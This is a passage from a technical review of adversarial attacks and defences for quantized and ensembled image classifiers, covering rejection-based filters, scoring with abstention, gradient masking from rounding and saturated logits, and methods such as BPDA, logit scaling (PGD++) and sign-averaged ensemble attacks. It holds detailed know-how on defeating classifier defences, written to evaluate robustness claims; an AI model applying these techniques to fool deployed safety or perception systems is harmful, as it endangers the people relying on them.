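| SVHN, BIM | 20 | 85 | 80 | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | 15 | 84 | 85 | 0 | 16 | about 100 |
| SVHN, SPSA | 22 | 80 | 78 | 2 | 20 | 91 |

The Carlini-Wagner row for SVHN adds up to 101 because the published figures are rounded. The FGSM row for SVHN looks like a misprint. The full-precision network classified 29% of the FGSM examples correctly, and the other four members were also right on 89% of those, so the ensemble should have answered about 26% of all the examples correctly, not 4%. A defence accuracy near 0.87 would fit and would match the 0.84 to 0.87 reported for FGSM examples from the 2- to 4-bit networks.

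The ensemble rarely recovers the correct class because the surrogate, the full-precision network, is also one of its members. On SVHN, where all five members must agree, the ensemble either rejects or misclassifies any example that fools the surrogate. Under BIM, the surrogate classified 5% of examples correctly, and so did the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble can overrule one fooled member, but only if the other four all classify the example correctly.

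On CIFAR-10, the 1-bit member alone did better than the ensemble against BIM, Carlini-Wagner and SPSA examples transferred from the full-precision network. Bernhard and colleagues' appendix shows that it classified 64% of them correctly without rejecting any. The ensemble's defence accuracy, which counts rejections as successes, was 44%, 60% and 41% respectively. On unaltered images, the 1-bit network was right about as often as the ensemble (79% against 78%) but wrong far more often (21% against 9%).

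The voting rule explains this. With m = 4, the full-precision, 2-, 3- and 4-bit members can agree on a wrong class without the 1-bit member, which transferred examples rarely fool. When all five must agree, the 1-bit member can block that answer. On SVHN, the 1-bit network was wrong on 29% of BIM examples and the ensemble on only 15%, but the ensemble was right on only 5%, compared with 71% for the 1-bit network. Using the 1-bit network alone is no solution either, because a direct Carlini-Wagner attack reduced its accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on SVHN.

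### What a rejection costs

Rejecting an image is a legitimate defence if there is a sensible next step, such as having a person check the image or having the camera take another. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign. The car may be unable to choose a response, and someone has to intervene.

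One way to account for rejections is to assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and c to a rejection. *ATRO* (2020) does this for two-class problems and requires c to be below 1/2, because a random guess has an average penalty of 1/2. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the average penalty is 0.11 for the full-precision network and about 0.09 + 0.13c for the ensemble. The ensemble's penalty is therefore lower only if c is below roughly 1/6, and SVHN gives almost the same threshold. Frequent enough attacks could justify using the ensemble at a higher c, but someone deploying it would have to estimate how frequent attacks are.

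An attacker may also want the system to reject images. When all members must agree, changing any one member's answer is enough. The SVHN ensemble failed to answer correctly on 95% of BIM examples from the full-precision network, mostly because it rejected them. Defence accuracy counts these rejections as successes, even though they would help an attacker who wanted to put the system out of service.

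A filter does not need to reject every attacked image. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that adversarially trained networks classify more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a filter should look for images the network will misclassify, whether or not they have been altered.

Disagreement between precisions may be a poor guide to ordinary mistakes. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested this on two small language models answering multiple-choice questions, with no attacker. An 8-bit copy gave the answer, and a copy at lower precision read the same question. They rated each warning score by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. For the smaller model, the best disagreement score reached 0.684, while the entropy of the 8-bit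 copy's answer, a measure of uncertainty that needs no second copy, reached 0.682. Adding random noise of the same size to the weights was about as informative as rounding them, so they found no evidence that the signal was specific to quantization.

Coarser rounding made disagreement a worse sign of error. A 3-bit copy was close to guessing, and it disagreed most with the 8-bit copy's confident answers, which were more likely to be right. Language models rounded after training may behave differently from image classifiers trained at low precision, but the result suggests an obvious baseline for the filter, a single network that rejects images when its confidence is low. Bernhard and colleagues did not make that comparison.

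### Scoring a classifier that may abstain

Counting every rejected attack as a success for the defense was common practice. *GAT* (2019) states it as a rule, and *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) includes it in its definition of adversarial accuracy. This is defensible as long as the same score also penalizes rejections of unaltered images.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines a classifier as robust on an image if it classifies the unaltered image correctly and no allowed change makes it output a wrong class. The classifier may reject altered versions but not the original, so a system that rejects everything scores zero. On CIFAR-10, Bernhard and colleagues report 78% of unaltered images correct and a defence accuracy of 44% under BIM. These are averages, so they show only that between 22%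 and 44% of images passed both tests. That range covers only one transferred attack, so the true robustness can be lower.

Chen and colleagues object that Tramèr's definition never counts rejecting a changed image as an error, even when the change is tiny. Their example is CCAT, an earlier method that rejects images when its confidence is low. On MNIST with a limit of 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images and scored 75.50% by Tramèr's definition. Yet for 99.30% of test images, it rejected some version changed by no more than 0.02. Chen and colleagues therefore report a curve of scores as a number α varies from 0 to 1, counting a rejection as an error if the change is at most α times the limit ε. At α = 0 this is Tramèr's definition, and at α = 1 every rejection is an error, as in ordinary robust accuracy.

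For BIM on CIFAR-10, the agreement filter can score at most 44% at α = 0 and at most 9% at α = 1. Measuring the rest of the curve would require another attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a rejection.

One can also report the error rate among answered images together with the share answered. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) aim to minimize this error under attack while requiring the classifier to answer at least a set share of attacked images. They found that several kinds of adversarial training raised robust accuracy but made the networks' uncertainty scores worse at picking out errors, which let confident wrong answers past the filter. The agreement filter answers 65% of BIM examples and gets 86% of those wrong. Because a filter can improve its score simply by rejecting more images, it helps to fix how many unaltered images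 each filter may reject when comparing them. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) does this with a threshold of 10%.

Tramèr also gives a way to check whether a claim is plausible. He proved that a classifier that is robust at distance ε with rejection can be turned into one that is equally robust at ε/2 without rejection. When the original classifier rejects an input, the new one searches within ε/2 of that input for a point that the original accepts, and outputs the class the original assigns to that point. If the attacker moved the image by at most ε/2, the unaltered image is within reach, so the search succeeds. The search can only find points within ε of the unaltered image, where the original classifier never outputs a wrong class.

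The search is far too slow to use, but the proof allows robustness claims with rejection to be compared with claims without it. Robustness of 90% at 8/255 with rejection implies 90% at 4/255 without it, whereas the best ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10 reached about 79%. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied robustness far beyond the state of the art, and later attacks broke many of them. The check applies to claims about every allowed change, so a good result against transferred examples alone can be true without implying such high robustness.

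### Later tests and the missing attack

Requiring agreement can reduce wrong answers when the attacker knows little. *Reinforcing the Robustness of a Deep Neural Network to Adversarial Examples*, a poster by Miyazato and colleagues, reports a test with three full-precision networks of different designs. The ensemble answered only when all three agreed. On transferred FGSM examples at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it was right on 55% of all images, wrong on 14%, and rejected the rest. Each network alone was right on 64% to 65% and wrong on the rest. The trade is useful if rejections do little harm, but FGSM is a weak attack.

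A harder test involved *BUZz* (2019), an ensemble whose members each apply a different secret transformation to the image and must all agree. The paper reported that increasing the ensemble from two members to eight raised defence accuracy under the MIM attack from 68% to 93%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 85% to 76%. In *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), Mahmood, van Dijk and colleagues attacked the ensemble with a surrogate trained on labels obtained by querying it. On CIFAR-10, the eight-member version did 66.7 points better than an undefended network under MIM, but 17 points worse on unaltered images. Seven of the nine defences they tested gained less than 25 points.

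Mahmood and colleagues suggest that rejection helps because a rejected image gives the attacker no class label for training the surrogate. But BUZz relies on secret transformations, so its success is little evidence about the effect of differences in precision. This attacker also never saw the weights.

Bernhard and colleagues call their defence "useless" once the attacker knows how the target device implements the model, and they cite Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), whose attacks bypassed ten detection methods. They also acknowledge that an attacker might guess from the hardware that the model is quantized and train quantized surrogates.

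Even the modest step of making the examples on a member of the ensemble, instead of on a full-precision surrogate, weakens the filter. With BIM examples made on the 2-bit member, defence accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 44% to 38%. With Carlini-Wagner examples made on the 3-bit member, it fell from 60% to 42%, and every answer the ensemble gave on those examples was wrong.

Each of these attacks optimized an example against only one member. The missing test would optimize a single example against several members at once, searching for a change within ε that makes at least m members output the same wrong class t. If the members were fooled into different wrong classes, the ensemble would reject the example. The attacker can try each wrong class in turn and should count a success only when the complete ensemble, with its real rounding and voting rule, outputs t.

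On CIFAR-10, this attacker could ignore the 1-bit member and concentrate on the other four, which already share many adversarial examples. On SVHN, the example would also have to fool the 1-bit member. Direct Carlini-Wagner attacks do fool it, but their largest change to any input value averages 0.10, about three times the 0.03 limit used for BIM. How often a single example within that limit could fool all five members is therefore an open question, and the high defence accuracy on SVHN does not settle it.

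## How can quantization make a gradient attack fail?

An attack on several quantized members at once needs gradients through all of them, and quantization can make those gradients zero or nearly zero in two ways. Rounding the activations makes the loss a step function, so its gradient is zero at almost every point. Very large logits also shrink the gradient, because they push the softmax output for the correct class so close to 1 that a small change to the image barely affects it.

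### Rounded activations

ZOO avoids derivatives by nudging a value up and down and comparing the outputs, but with a small nudge, both values usually stay on the same flat step. For example, the 2-bit quantizer has borders at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. If x = 0.40 is nudged by 0.001 each way, both nudged values round to 0.333, so the estimated slope is 0. At x = 0.4995, one rounds to 0.333 and the other to 0.667, so the estimate is 0.333/0.002, or about 167. Only about 0.6% of the values between 0 and 1 are close enough to a border to give the large estimate. The staircase's average slope of 1 would be useful, but each measurement gives either 0 or about 167.

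In a quantized network, a small change to one pixel slightly shifts many activations. Most still round to the same level and a few jump to another, so ZOO's gradient estimate for that pixel is either zero or far too large. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that Bernhard and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 when they attacked each network directly. Every network below 32 bits has rounded weights and activations.

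| Network | No attack | ZOO | Carlini-Wagner | BIM | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 89 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 1-bit | 79 | 56 | 11 | 66 | 16 |
| 2-bit | 87 | 83 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3-bit | 88 | 76 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 4-bit | 88 | 73 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

ZOO and Carlini-Wagner optimize nearly the same objective, and both succeed at full precision. At 2 to 4 bits, networks kept 73% to 83% accuracy under ZOO but only 5% to 9% under Carlini-Wagner. The main difference is that Carlini-Wagner got its gradients from the straight-through estimator, which ignores the steps that rounding creates. Rounding the activations probably caused ZOO to fail, because ZOO reduced accuracy to 0% on all four networks that had only their weights rounded.

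When ZOO succeeded, it often made much smaller changes to the image. On the 2-bit network, the changes in its successful examples had an average L2 size of 0.13, compared with 0.60 for Carlini-Wagner. Bernhard and colleagues take this as a sign that ZOO estimates the gradient better than the straight-through estimator where the loss is smooth. But ZOO lowered the 2-bit network's accuracy by only about 4 points, so its few successes probably came from images that were already close to a border between classes. On the 4-bit network, its successful changes were larger than Carlini-Wagner's (1.09 against 0.60), which also doesn't fit their explanation.

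SPSA needs no gradients either, but it worked far better than ZOO. It changes all the pixels at once, so more activations move to a different quantization level in each comparison, and combining many comparisons smooths out the steps that quantization creates.

The gap between BIM (66%) and SPSA (16%) on the 1-bit network is the clearest sign of masking in the table, because an attack that follows the network's gradients should not do 50 points worse than one that estimates them from outputs. Bernhard and colleagues attribute the gap to rounded activations. However, their SPSA attack uses the difference between logits, while BIM uses the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the softmax output, so saturated logits could account for part of the gap.

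### Replacing the backward pass

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker use gradients despite the rounding. Athalye and colleagues begin with a defence that passes the image through a cleaning step g before the classifier f. The step g has no useful derivative, but it changes the image only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x. The derivative of x with respect to itself is 1, which suggests the approximation

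∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

The attacker therefore applies g on the forward pass and skips it on the backward pass. This is the straight-through estimator, used for an attack rather than training.

In a quantized network, the attacker treats each rounding step in the same way. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, write this as

y = x + stop_gradient[ Quantize(x) − x ]

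The stop_gradient instruction makes the software treat the bracketed term as a constant when it computes derivatives. The two x terms cancel on the forward pass, leaving Quantize(x). On the backward pass, only the first x contributes to the derivative, so the slope is 1.

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the output of the 2-bit quantizer, starting from x = 0.40, in steps of 0.03. The true slope is 0, so an attack that uses it never moves. An attack that uses the straight-through estimator instead moves x to 0.43, 0.46, 0.49 and 0.52. The output stays at 0.333 for the first three steps and jumps to 0.667 on the fourth. This delay is one reason to run the attack for many steps.

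If the attacker also removed the rounding from the forward pass, the attack would target an unrounded network and would have to rely on the examples transferring to the quantized one. With the rounding kept in the forward pass, each new gradient depends on the activations that the quantized network actually produces.

*StableQAT* (2026), a paper on training low-precision networks, describes a large mismatch between the estimator's slope and the rounding step, which is most harmful at very low bit-widths. The resulting bias is a bigger problem for training than for an attacker, who only needs the direction to be roughly right over many steps.

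Results from Lin and colleagues suggest that the estimator is often good enough for an attack. They used it to attack normally trained Wide ResNets with rounded activations on CIFAR-10. A single FGSM step at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 39% at full precision, 30% at 5 bits, 19% at 4 bits, 14% at 3 bits and 8.5% at 2 bits. These quantized networks therefore look weaker than the full-precision one when the attack has usable gradients.

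### Saturated logits

Masking can also arise after the last layer, where the loss turns logits into probabilities. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, studied this in binary networks, which have 1-bit weights and sometimes 1-bit activations too. The usual cross-entropy loss is L = −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the correct class. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the image is

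∂L/∂x = (p − y) · J

The bracket is the error signal. In it, **p** lists the probabilities of all the classes, and y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. J, the Jacobian, holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every input value. If the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, every entry in the error signal is close to 0, so the gradient is also close to 0, even if the logits respond strongly to the image.

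Suppose there are ten classes and the correct one has a logit 30 higher than each of the others. Its probability is

1 / (1 + 9e⁻³⁰) ≈ 1 − 0.0000000000008

The closest number below 1 that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 1 − 0.00000006, so the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1. This makes the error signal for the correct class exactly zero, while the error signals for the nine wrong classes are still about 10⁻¹³ each. PGD can still work with these because it uses only the sign of the gradient, but the gradient no longer includes the part that lowers the correct class's score. If the gap is more than about 100, the other nine error signals also round to zero and PGD has no gradient to use.

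Gupta and Ajanthan's remedy is to multiply all the logits by a positive number β before the softmax. This does not change their order, so the network predicts the same class for every possible image, and an example that fools the scaled network also fools the original. With β = 0.1, the gap of 30 becomes 3, and the probability of the correct class becomes

1 / (1 + 9e⁻³) ≈ 0.69

The error signal is now −0.31 for the correct class and about 0.034 for each of the others. Gupta and Ajanthan call PGD with this scaling PGD++. The scaling solves a problem that defensive distillation also caused, and that Carlini and Wagner avoided by attacking the logits directly.

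β can also be too small. The gradient of the scaled loss is β(p − y)·J, with p computed from the scaled logits, so it shrinks to zero with β. PGD discards the size of the gradient, but a very small β also makes the class probabilities nearly equal. The attack then pushes towards all the wrong classes equally instead of concentrating on the ones it could reach. This may be why a fixed β of 0.1 weakened PGD against an adversarially trained full-precision network, whose error signal was already strong. Accuracy after the attack rose from 49% to 61%.

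Gupta and Ajanthan propose two ways to choose β. Network Jacobian Scaling (NJS) looks at the singular values of J, which measure how much the network stretches small changes to the image on the way to the logits. It sets β to 1 divided by their average, estimated from 100 test images, so that the average stretch becomes 1. If the correct class still has a probability above 1 − ρ, where ρ is 0.01 by default, the method lowers β further. For d classes and a gap γ between the highest and lowest logits, it is enough that

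β < ln[ (d − 1)(1 − ρ) / ρ ] / γ

In the example above, with d = 10 and γ = 30, this is ln(891)/30, or about 0.23.

The other method, Hessian Norm Scaling (HNS), chooses a separate β for each image. The Hessian describes how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. If β is close to 0 or very large, the gradient stays near zero however the image changes, so the Hessian is small. HNS tries 100 values of β and keeps the one that gives the largest Hessian. It doesn't need ρ, but it is slower. Making one FGSM example took 0.015 seconds without scaling, 0.016 with NJS and 0.093 with HNS.

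### What scaling the logits revealed

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that Gupta and Ajanthan reported on CIFAR-10. All attacks limited the perturbation to 8/255. After rounding, the PGD++ results are the same for both ways of choosing β.

| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | AutoPGD | Square Attack | PGD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
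| ResNet-18, 1-bit weights | 93.2 | 27.0 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, 1-bit weights and activations | 87.7 | 8.6 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 21.5 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16, 1-bit weights | 91.5 | 47.3 | 38.5 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16, 1-bit weights and activations | 89.7 | 78.0 | 59.3 | 0.4 | 16.7 | 0.0 |

On the ResNet-18 with 1-bit weights, scaling the logits reduced accuracy under PGD from 26.98% to 0%. On the VGG-16 with 1-bit weights and activations, it reduced accuracy from 78.01% to about 0.01%. Under ordinary PGD alone, the VGG-16 would have seemed to be one of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, and even 20 random restarts would have left its accuracy at 59%. Gupta and Ajanthan also tried many step sizes on the ResNet-18s, but none reduced the binary networks' accuracy to zero.

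AutoPGD adjusts its own step size. Here it used a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which avoids the saturated softmax. With this loss, both AutoPGD and ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with 1-bit weights to 0%, so the cross-entropy loss was the only reason PGD had failed on that network. The new loss helped less on the fully binary ResNet-18, which kept 5% accuracy under PGD and 6% under AutoPGD.

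Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It left at most 2.3% accuracy on the four networks with ordinary activations but 17% and 21% on the two fully binary ones. Rounded activations seem to hinder random search too, perhaps because many trial changes have no effect on the output. On the fully binary ResNet-18, Square Attack did worse than ordinary PGD, so comparing those two attacks would not have revealed masking.

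PGD++ still relies on the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the 1-bit activations. Its success therefore shows that the estimator can work even at 1 bit when the loss is not saturated. This makes it more plausible that a saturated loss contributed to BIM's failure on Bernhard and colleagues' 1-bit network. Running BIM on the logits, or on scaled logits, would have shown whether it did.

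The attack was less effective under an L2 limit. PGD++ left a fully binary ResNet-50 with 7% accuracy using NJS and 9% using HNS, compared with less than 0.1% for the full-precision version.

Gupta and Ajanthan also measured the gradients, and the results complicate their explanation. The average size of the error signal was 0.009 for the full-precision ResNet-18, 0.006 with 1-bit weights, and 0.009 with 1-bit weights and activations. PGD still defeated the full-precision network completely, so a small average error signal is not enough to stop the attack.

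The number of zeros in the gradient is more informative. For an image with 3,072 values, the vector of gradient signs has a Euclidean length of about 55 if none of them is zero. The average length was about 55 for the full-precision network and 44 for the one with 1-bit weights. If every image's gradient had either no zeros or only zeros, about 21% of images would have had only zeros, which is not far from the 27% that survived PGD. The fully binary ResNet-18 did not have these missing gradients. PGD could always change the image on that network but often moved it in a poor direction, which would be expected if the gradient had lost the part that comes from the correct class or if the straight-through estimator was inaccurate.

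Their argument for ruling out shattered gradients is also weak for fully binary networks. They reason that binary networks can learn from scratch and make no random choices, so the gradients can only be vanishing or exploding. But networks with 1-bit activations can learn only because training uses a substitute for the missing derivative. Saturated logits and rounding probably both affect these networks, and scaling the logits reduces the problem enough for PGD to succeed.

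### Can rounding the weights alone mask gradients?

Bernhard and colleagues saw no gradient masking when they quantized only the weights. On CIFAR-10, BIM left their four weight-only networks (1 to 4 bits) with 6% to 8% accuracy, about the same as the full-precision network's 7%, while ZOO and SPSA left 0%. Gupta and Ajanthan saw a lot of masking with 1-bit weights and almost the same perturbation limit. PGD left accuracy at 9% on DenseNet-121, 27% on ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, 43% on ResNet-50 and 47% on VGG-16, but PGD++ reduced all five to 0%.

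The most likely explanation is that the two groups binarized different layers. Gupta and Ajanthan binarized every layer, while Bernhard and colleagues never quantized the input layer or the last dense layer. The last layer matters most because it produces the logits. In ResNet-18, each logit is a weighted sum of 512 features. If the weights can only be −1 or 1, the network can't shrink the logits by learning smaller weights. A full-precision layer with the same signs but weights of size 0.05 would produce logits 20 times smaller, reducing a gap of 30 between logits to a harmless 1.5. Gupta and Ajanthan's measurements are consistent with this explanation, since the average singular value of J was 35 with 1-bit weights and 8 at full precision.

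Results on ImageNet support the same explanation. Fully binary networks perform poorly on ImageNet, so researchers usually keep the first and last layers at full precision and add learned scaling factors to the other layers. Gupta and Ajanthan report that networks built this way showed no gradient masking, and that ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks always succeeded against them.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the last layer, because the ImageNet networks also had scaling factors and the two CIFAR-10 studies also differed in architecture and training method. The direct test would be to train the same network with and without a binary last layer and run PGD on both. Until someone does that, a full-precision last layer is a reason to expect less saturation, but saturation still needs to be checked. Rounded activations can also still make an attack fail, as they did for ZOO on Bernhard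 and colleagues' networks, whose last layer had full precision.

Gupta and Ajanthan tested only 1-bit networks. They expect their attacks to also expose false robustness at higher bit-widths when poor gradients cause it.

### Tanh and ReLU6

The function that prepares an activation for rounding can also mask gradients. Designers can use different functions to bring activations into the fixed range a quantizer needs. Tanh smoothly squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. ReLU6 replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 6 with 6, and leaves the rest unchanged.

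In 2018, Rakin and colleagues proposed a tanh-based quantizer as a defence. Lin and colleagues later trained three ResNet-18s on PGD examples from CIFAR-10, one at full precision and two with 2-bit quantization. They attacked each network with PGD, both directly and with examples made on a separately trained VGG-16.

| Network | No attack | Direct attack | Transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
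| Full precision | 83.5 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| 2-bit, tanh | 81.6 | 71.0 | 61.6 |
| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 79.0 | 48.9 | 59.4 |

The tanh network looks 20 points more robust than the full-precision one if we consider only the direct attack, which left it with 71.0% accuracy. But transferred examples reduced its accuracy to 61.6%. A white-box attacker could have used those same examples, so the 71.0% overstates the network's robustness. The direct attack was stronger than the transferred examples on the other two networks, as expected. The ReLU6 network showed no sign of masking and no gain in robustness.

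Lin and colleagues blame the shape of tanh but did not measure the gradients. The straight-through estimator skips only the rounding step, so the backward pass still includes the slope of tanh. That slope is 1 at an input of 0, about 0.01 at 3 and about 0.0002 at 5. Units with large inputs therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient, even if a somewhat larger change to the image could flip them to another level. ReLU6 has a slope of 1 between 0 and 6, so it doesn't weaken the gradient in that range, though it passes no gradient outside it.

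If this account is right, an attacker can get around the problem with BPDA, because the backward pass doesn't have to use the true slope of tanh. Athalye and colleagues note that the method can also improve the gradients of networks that are already differentiable. An attacker could replace tanh with a straight line on the backward pass, or try several slopes and keep the one that raises the real network's loss most. Lin and colleagues did not test such an attack, so the true robustness of the tanh network may be well below 61.6%.

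### Networks with 8 bits

Most networks on small devices use 8 bits, where the levels are 17 times closer together than at 4 bits, but direct attacks can still fail on them. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) collects results from Costa and Pinto, who directly attacked the 32-bit and 8-bit versions of a small CIFAR-10 network. The table gives each version's accuracy, in percent, under each attack. The first three attacks use class scores, and the last two use only the final label.

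| Attack | 32-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| ZOO | 24.7 | 87.5 |
| Square Attack (L∞) | 6.1 | 82.3 |
| Square Attack (L2) | 47.3 | 67.8 |
| Boundary | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| GeoDA | 11.0 | 13.0 |

ZOO did not fool the 8-bit network on any additional images. Rounding the input erases changes of less than about 0.002, so ZOO estimates a slope of exactly zero when it changes the input by less than that.

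The 82.3% accuracy under Square Attack isn't real robustness, because the attack missed adversarial examples that were well within its reach. The L∞ version made changes of about 0.01, yet Costa and Pinto's AutoAttack examples, made on the 32-bit version of the network with no change larger than 0.005, reduced the same 8-bit network's accuracy to 10%. One possible reason is that these networks also round their output scores. With 8 bits between 0 and 1, the scores are about 0.004 apart, so a very confident network returns the same score for many different trial changes, and random search can't identify which of them helped.

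The Boundary and GeoDA attacks use only the network's predicted label, and they succeeded at both precisions. But the largest change they made to any input value averaged 0.08 on the 8-bit network, compared with 0.01 and 0.03 respectively on the 32-bit one. Because 0.08 is well above 8/255 (about 0.03), these successes show little about robustness at that limit.

These results also count against Huang and colleagues' claim that attackers easily get around masking in quantized networks with Expectation over Transformation, black-box search or transferred examples. Expectation over Transformation works by averaging over random choices, and ordinary rounding makes none. Black-box search failed here in three cases out of five, while transferred examples worked best.

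Costa and Pinto ran no white-box attacks on the quantized networks because they considered exact gradients impossible to compute. In the software they used, the number of bits after the binary point differs between layers, and even between the weights and activations of one layer. They argue that an attacker would have to convert the network back to full precision, which amounts to a transfer attack.

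Huckelberry and colleagues got around the problem by training a surrogate, a full-precision ResNet-50, on the labels the 8-bit network gave to 50,000 images. They then ran PGD on the surrogate. With pixel changes limited to 8/255, the resulting examples left 38.0% accuracy on the 8-bit network and 40.2% on the 32-bit one. The attack worked about equally well at both precisions, which is evidence against their conclusion that it exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. The older score-based attacks, by contrast, did worse on the 8-bit network. Their claim to beat those attacks by more than 20 points also compares attacks with different limits, since their PGD examples changed values by up to 0.03 and the L∞ version of Square Attack by only 0.01.

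An attacker who has the weights can do better than a surrogate by simulating the 8-bit network, even if exact gradients are unavailable on the device. The simulation rounds every number to the level the device would use but stores it in ordinary 32-bit format, so the straight-through estimator works as usual. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, did this for two small networks that use brain signals (EEG) to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. They then ran a quantized version on a small NVIDIA board, which used 8-bit arithmetic where it could and 32-bit arithmetic elsewhere. The simulation and the board gave the same answer on 95% to 98% of the attacked signals.

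Rehman and Shafique also checked for masking. They quantized EEGNet, one of the two networks, either after or during training, and attacked each version using 20-step PGD with five restarts.

| EEGNet version | No attack | Direct PGD | Examples from the 32-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 57.4 | 22.8 | – |
| 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.4 | 22.6 | 22.8 |
| 8-bit, trained with rounding | 57.5 | 22.5 | 22.7 |

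The direct attack was very slightly stronger than the transferred one, as expected when gradients work. In a pilot run, 10, 20 and 50 steps gave the same accuracy, so the attack had converged. The gradients of the 32-bit and 8-bit versions had a cosine similarity of 0.998. Costa and Pinto measured 0.00 for their 8-bit image classifier, which adds to the suspicion that vanishing gradients distorted their comparison.

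Rounding to 8 bits does not necessarily mask gradients when the attacker simulates the network and uses the straight-through estimator. The evidence comes from two small networks with one kind of data, and the result may not hold at 4 bits or fewer, where each rounding step distorts the signal far more.

*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports the accuracy of image classifiers after 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03. Accuracy was 3% for a full-precision network, 8% for a network quantized after training, and 53% for a network trained with quantization. The paper presents the 53% as a benefit of quantization-aware training, but its main text includes no transferred PGD examples or logit-based attack that could rule out gradient masking.

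Two results give reason to doubt the 53%. Doubling ε from 0.015 to 0.03 lowered accuracy only from 59% to 53%, whereas doubling the limit for an effective attack usually lowers it much further. The same PGD attack left an adversarially trained full-precision network with 75% accuracy, compared with 51% in Lin and colleagues' experiment, so the attack may have been weak even without rounding. Rerunning it with scaled logits and testing adversarial examples from the full-precision network would take little extra work and could show whether the 53% is real.

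## How can combining networks make an attack fail?

An attacker may get a good gradient from every member of an ensemble and still fail, because combining the members' outputs can mask those gradients again. This can happen without rounding, and most of the evidence comes from full-precision ensembles.

A majority vote is the simplest case. Suppose three members favour "cat" over "dog" by 5, 3 and 0.2 logits. An attack that cuts these leads to 1, 1 and 0.1 has come much closer to success, but the vote is still three to none. The vote count changes only when a member's top class changes, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, like a rounded activation's.

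Averaged probabilities vary smoothly, but they can saturate. With two classes and a lead of k logits, a member gives the correct class the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵏ), and the slope of p with respect to k is p(1 − p). The slope is about 0.20 for a lead of 1 and 0.00005 for a lead of 10. If two members have leads of 10 and a third has a lead of 1, nearly all of the gradient comes from the third. The attack can push that member's probability for the correct class to zero, but the average is still 0.67. To lower the average further, the attack must change a confident member, which provides almost no gradient.

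Gradients can also cancel. Brightening a pixel may raise one member's loss and lower another's, so the average gradient for that pixel is close to zero. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes several training methods that encourage such differences to make adversarial examples transfer less between members. GAL penalizes gradients that point the same way. TRS does this too and also smooths the members. ADP encourages members to spread probability differently over the classes they did not choose. DVERGE trains each member on adversarial examples made from the others.

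Finally, one member may have much larger gradients than the rest, which Ravikumar and colleagues call "gradient domination". Suppose three members have gradients of 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1 at one pixel. The average is about 0.23, so PGD brightens the pixel. This raises the first member's loss but lowers the loss of the other two, and the attack has to fool two of the three to change the majority vote.

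### Averaging signs instead of gradients

The usual attack on an ensemble averages the members' gradients g₁ to g_N and then takes the sign:

direction = sign( (g₁ + … + g_N) / N )

This is the same as averaging the members' losses. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of transfer attacks, also describes averaging the probabilities or the logits. It also covers SVRE, which adjusts the average gradient according to how much the models' gradients vary. Attackers developed these methods to make examples on several surrogates together, but the same calculations work when the ensemble is the target.

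Ravikumar and colleagues' alternative, Average Gradient Direction (A-GD), takes the signs first:

direction = sign( (sign g₁ + … + sign g_N) / N )

At the pixel above, the signs are +1, −1 and −1. Their average is −1/3, so A-GD darkens the pixel and raises the loss of two members.

A rough calculation shows how much this can help over a whole image. Suppose one of three members has by far the largest gradient at every pixel, and the members' signs are unrelated. The averaged gradient matches the dominant member's sign everywhere, but matches each other member's sign at only half the pixels, no better than chance. The A-GD direction matches every member's sign at three quarters of the pixels, so one step raises each member's loss by roughly half as much as a direct attack on that member would.

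Ravikumar and colleagues also tried changing only the pixels where all members agree on the sign. If the signs were unrelated, three members would all agree on a quarter of the pixels, and five on about 6%. This attack did become less effective as they added members.

With the limit set at ε = 0.01, A-GD succeeded up to 1.56 times as often as existing attacks, for about the same amount of computation. But at about ε = 0.03, the other attacks came close to A-GD's success rate on an ensemble of one ordinary network and two with 1-bit and 2-bit inputs. A-GD also weights every member equally, including members it has already fooled.

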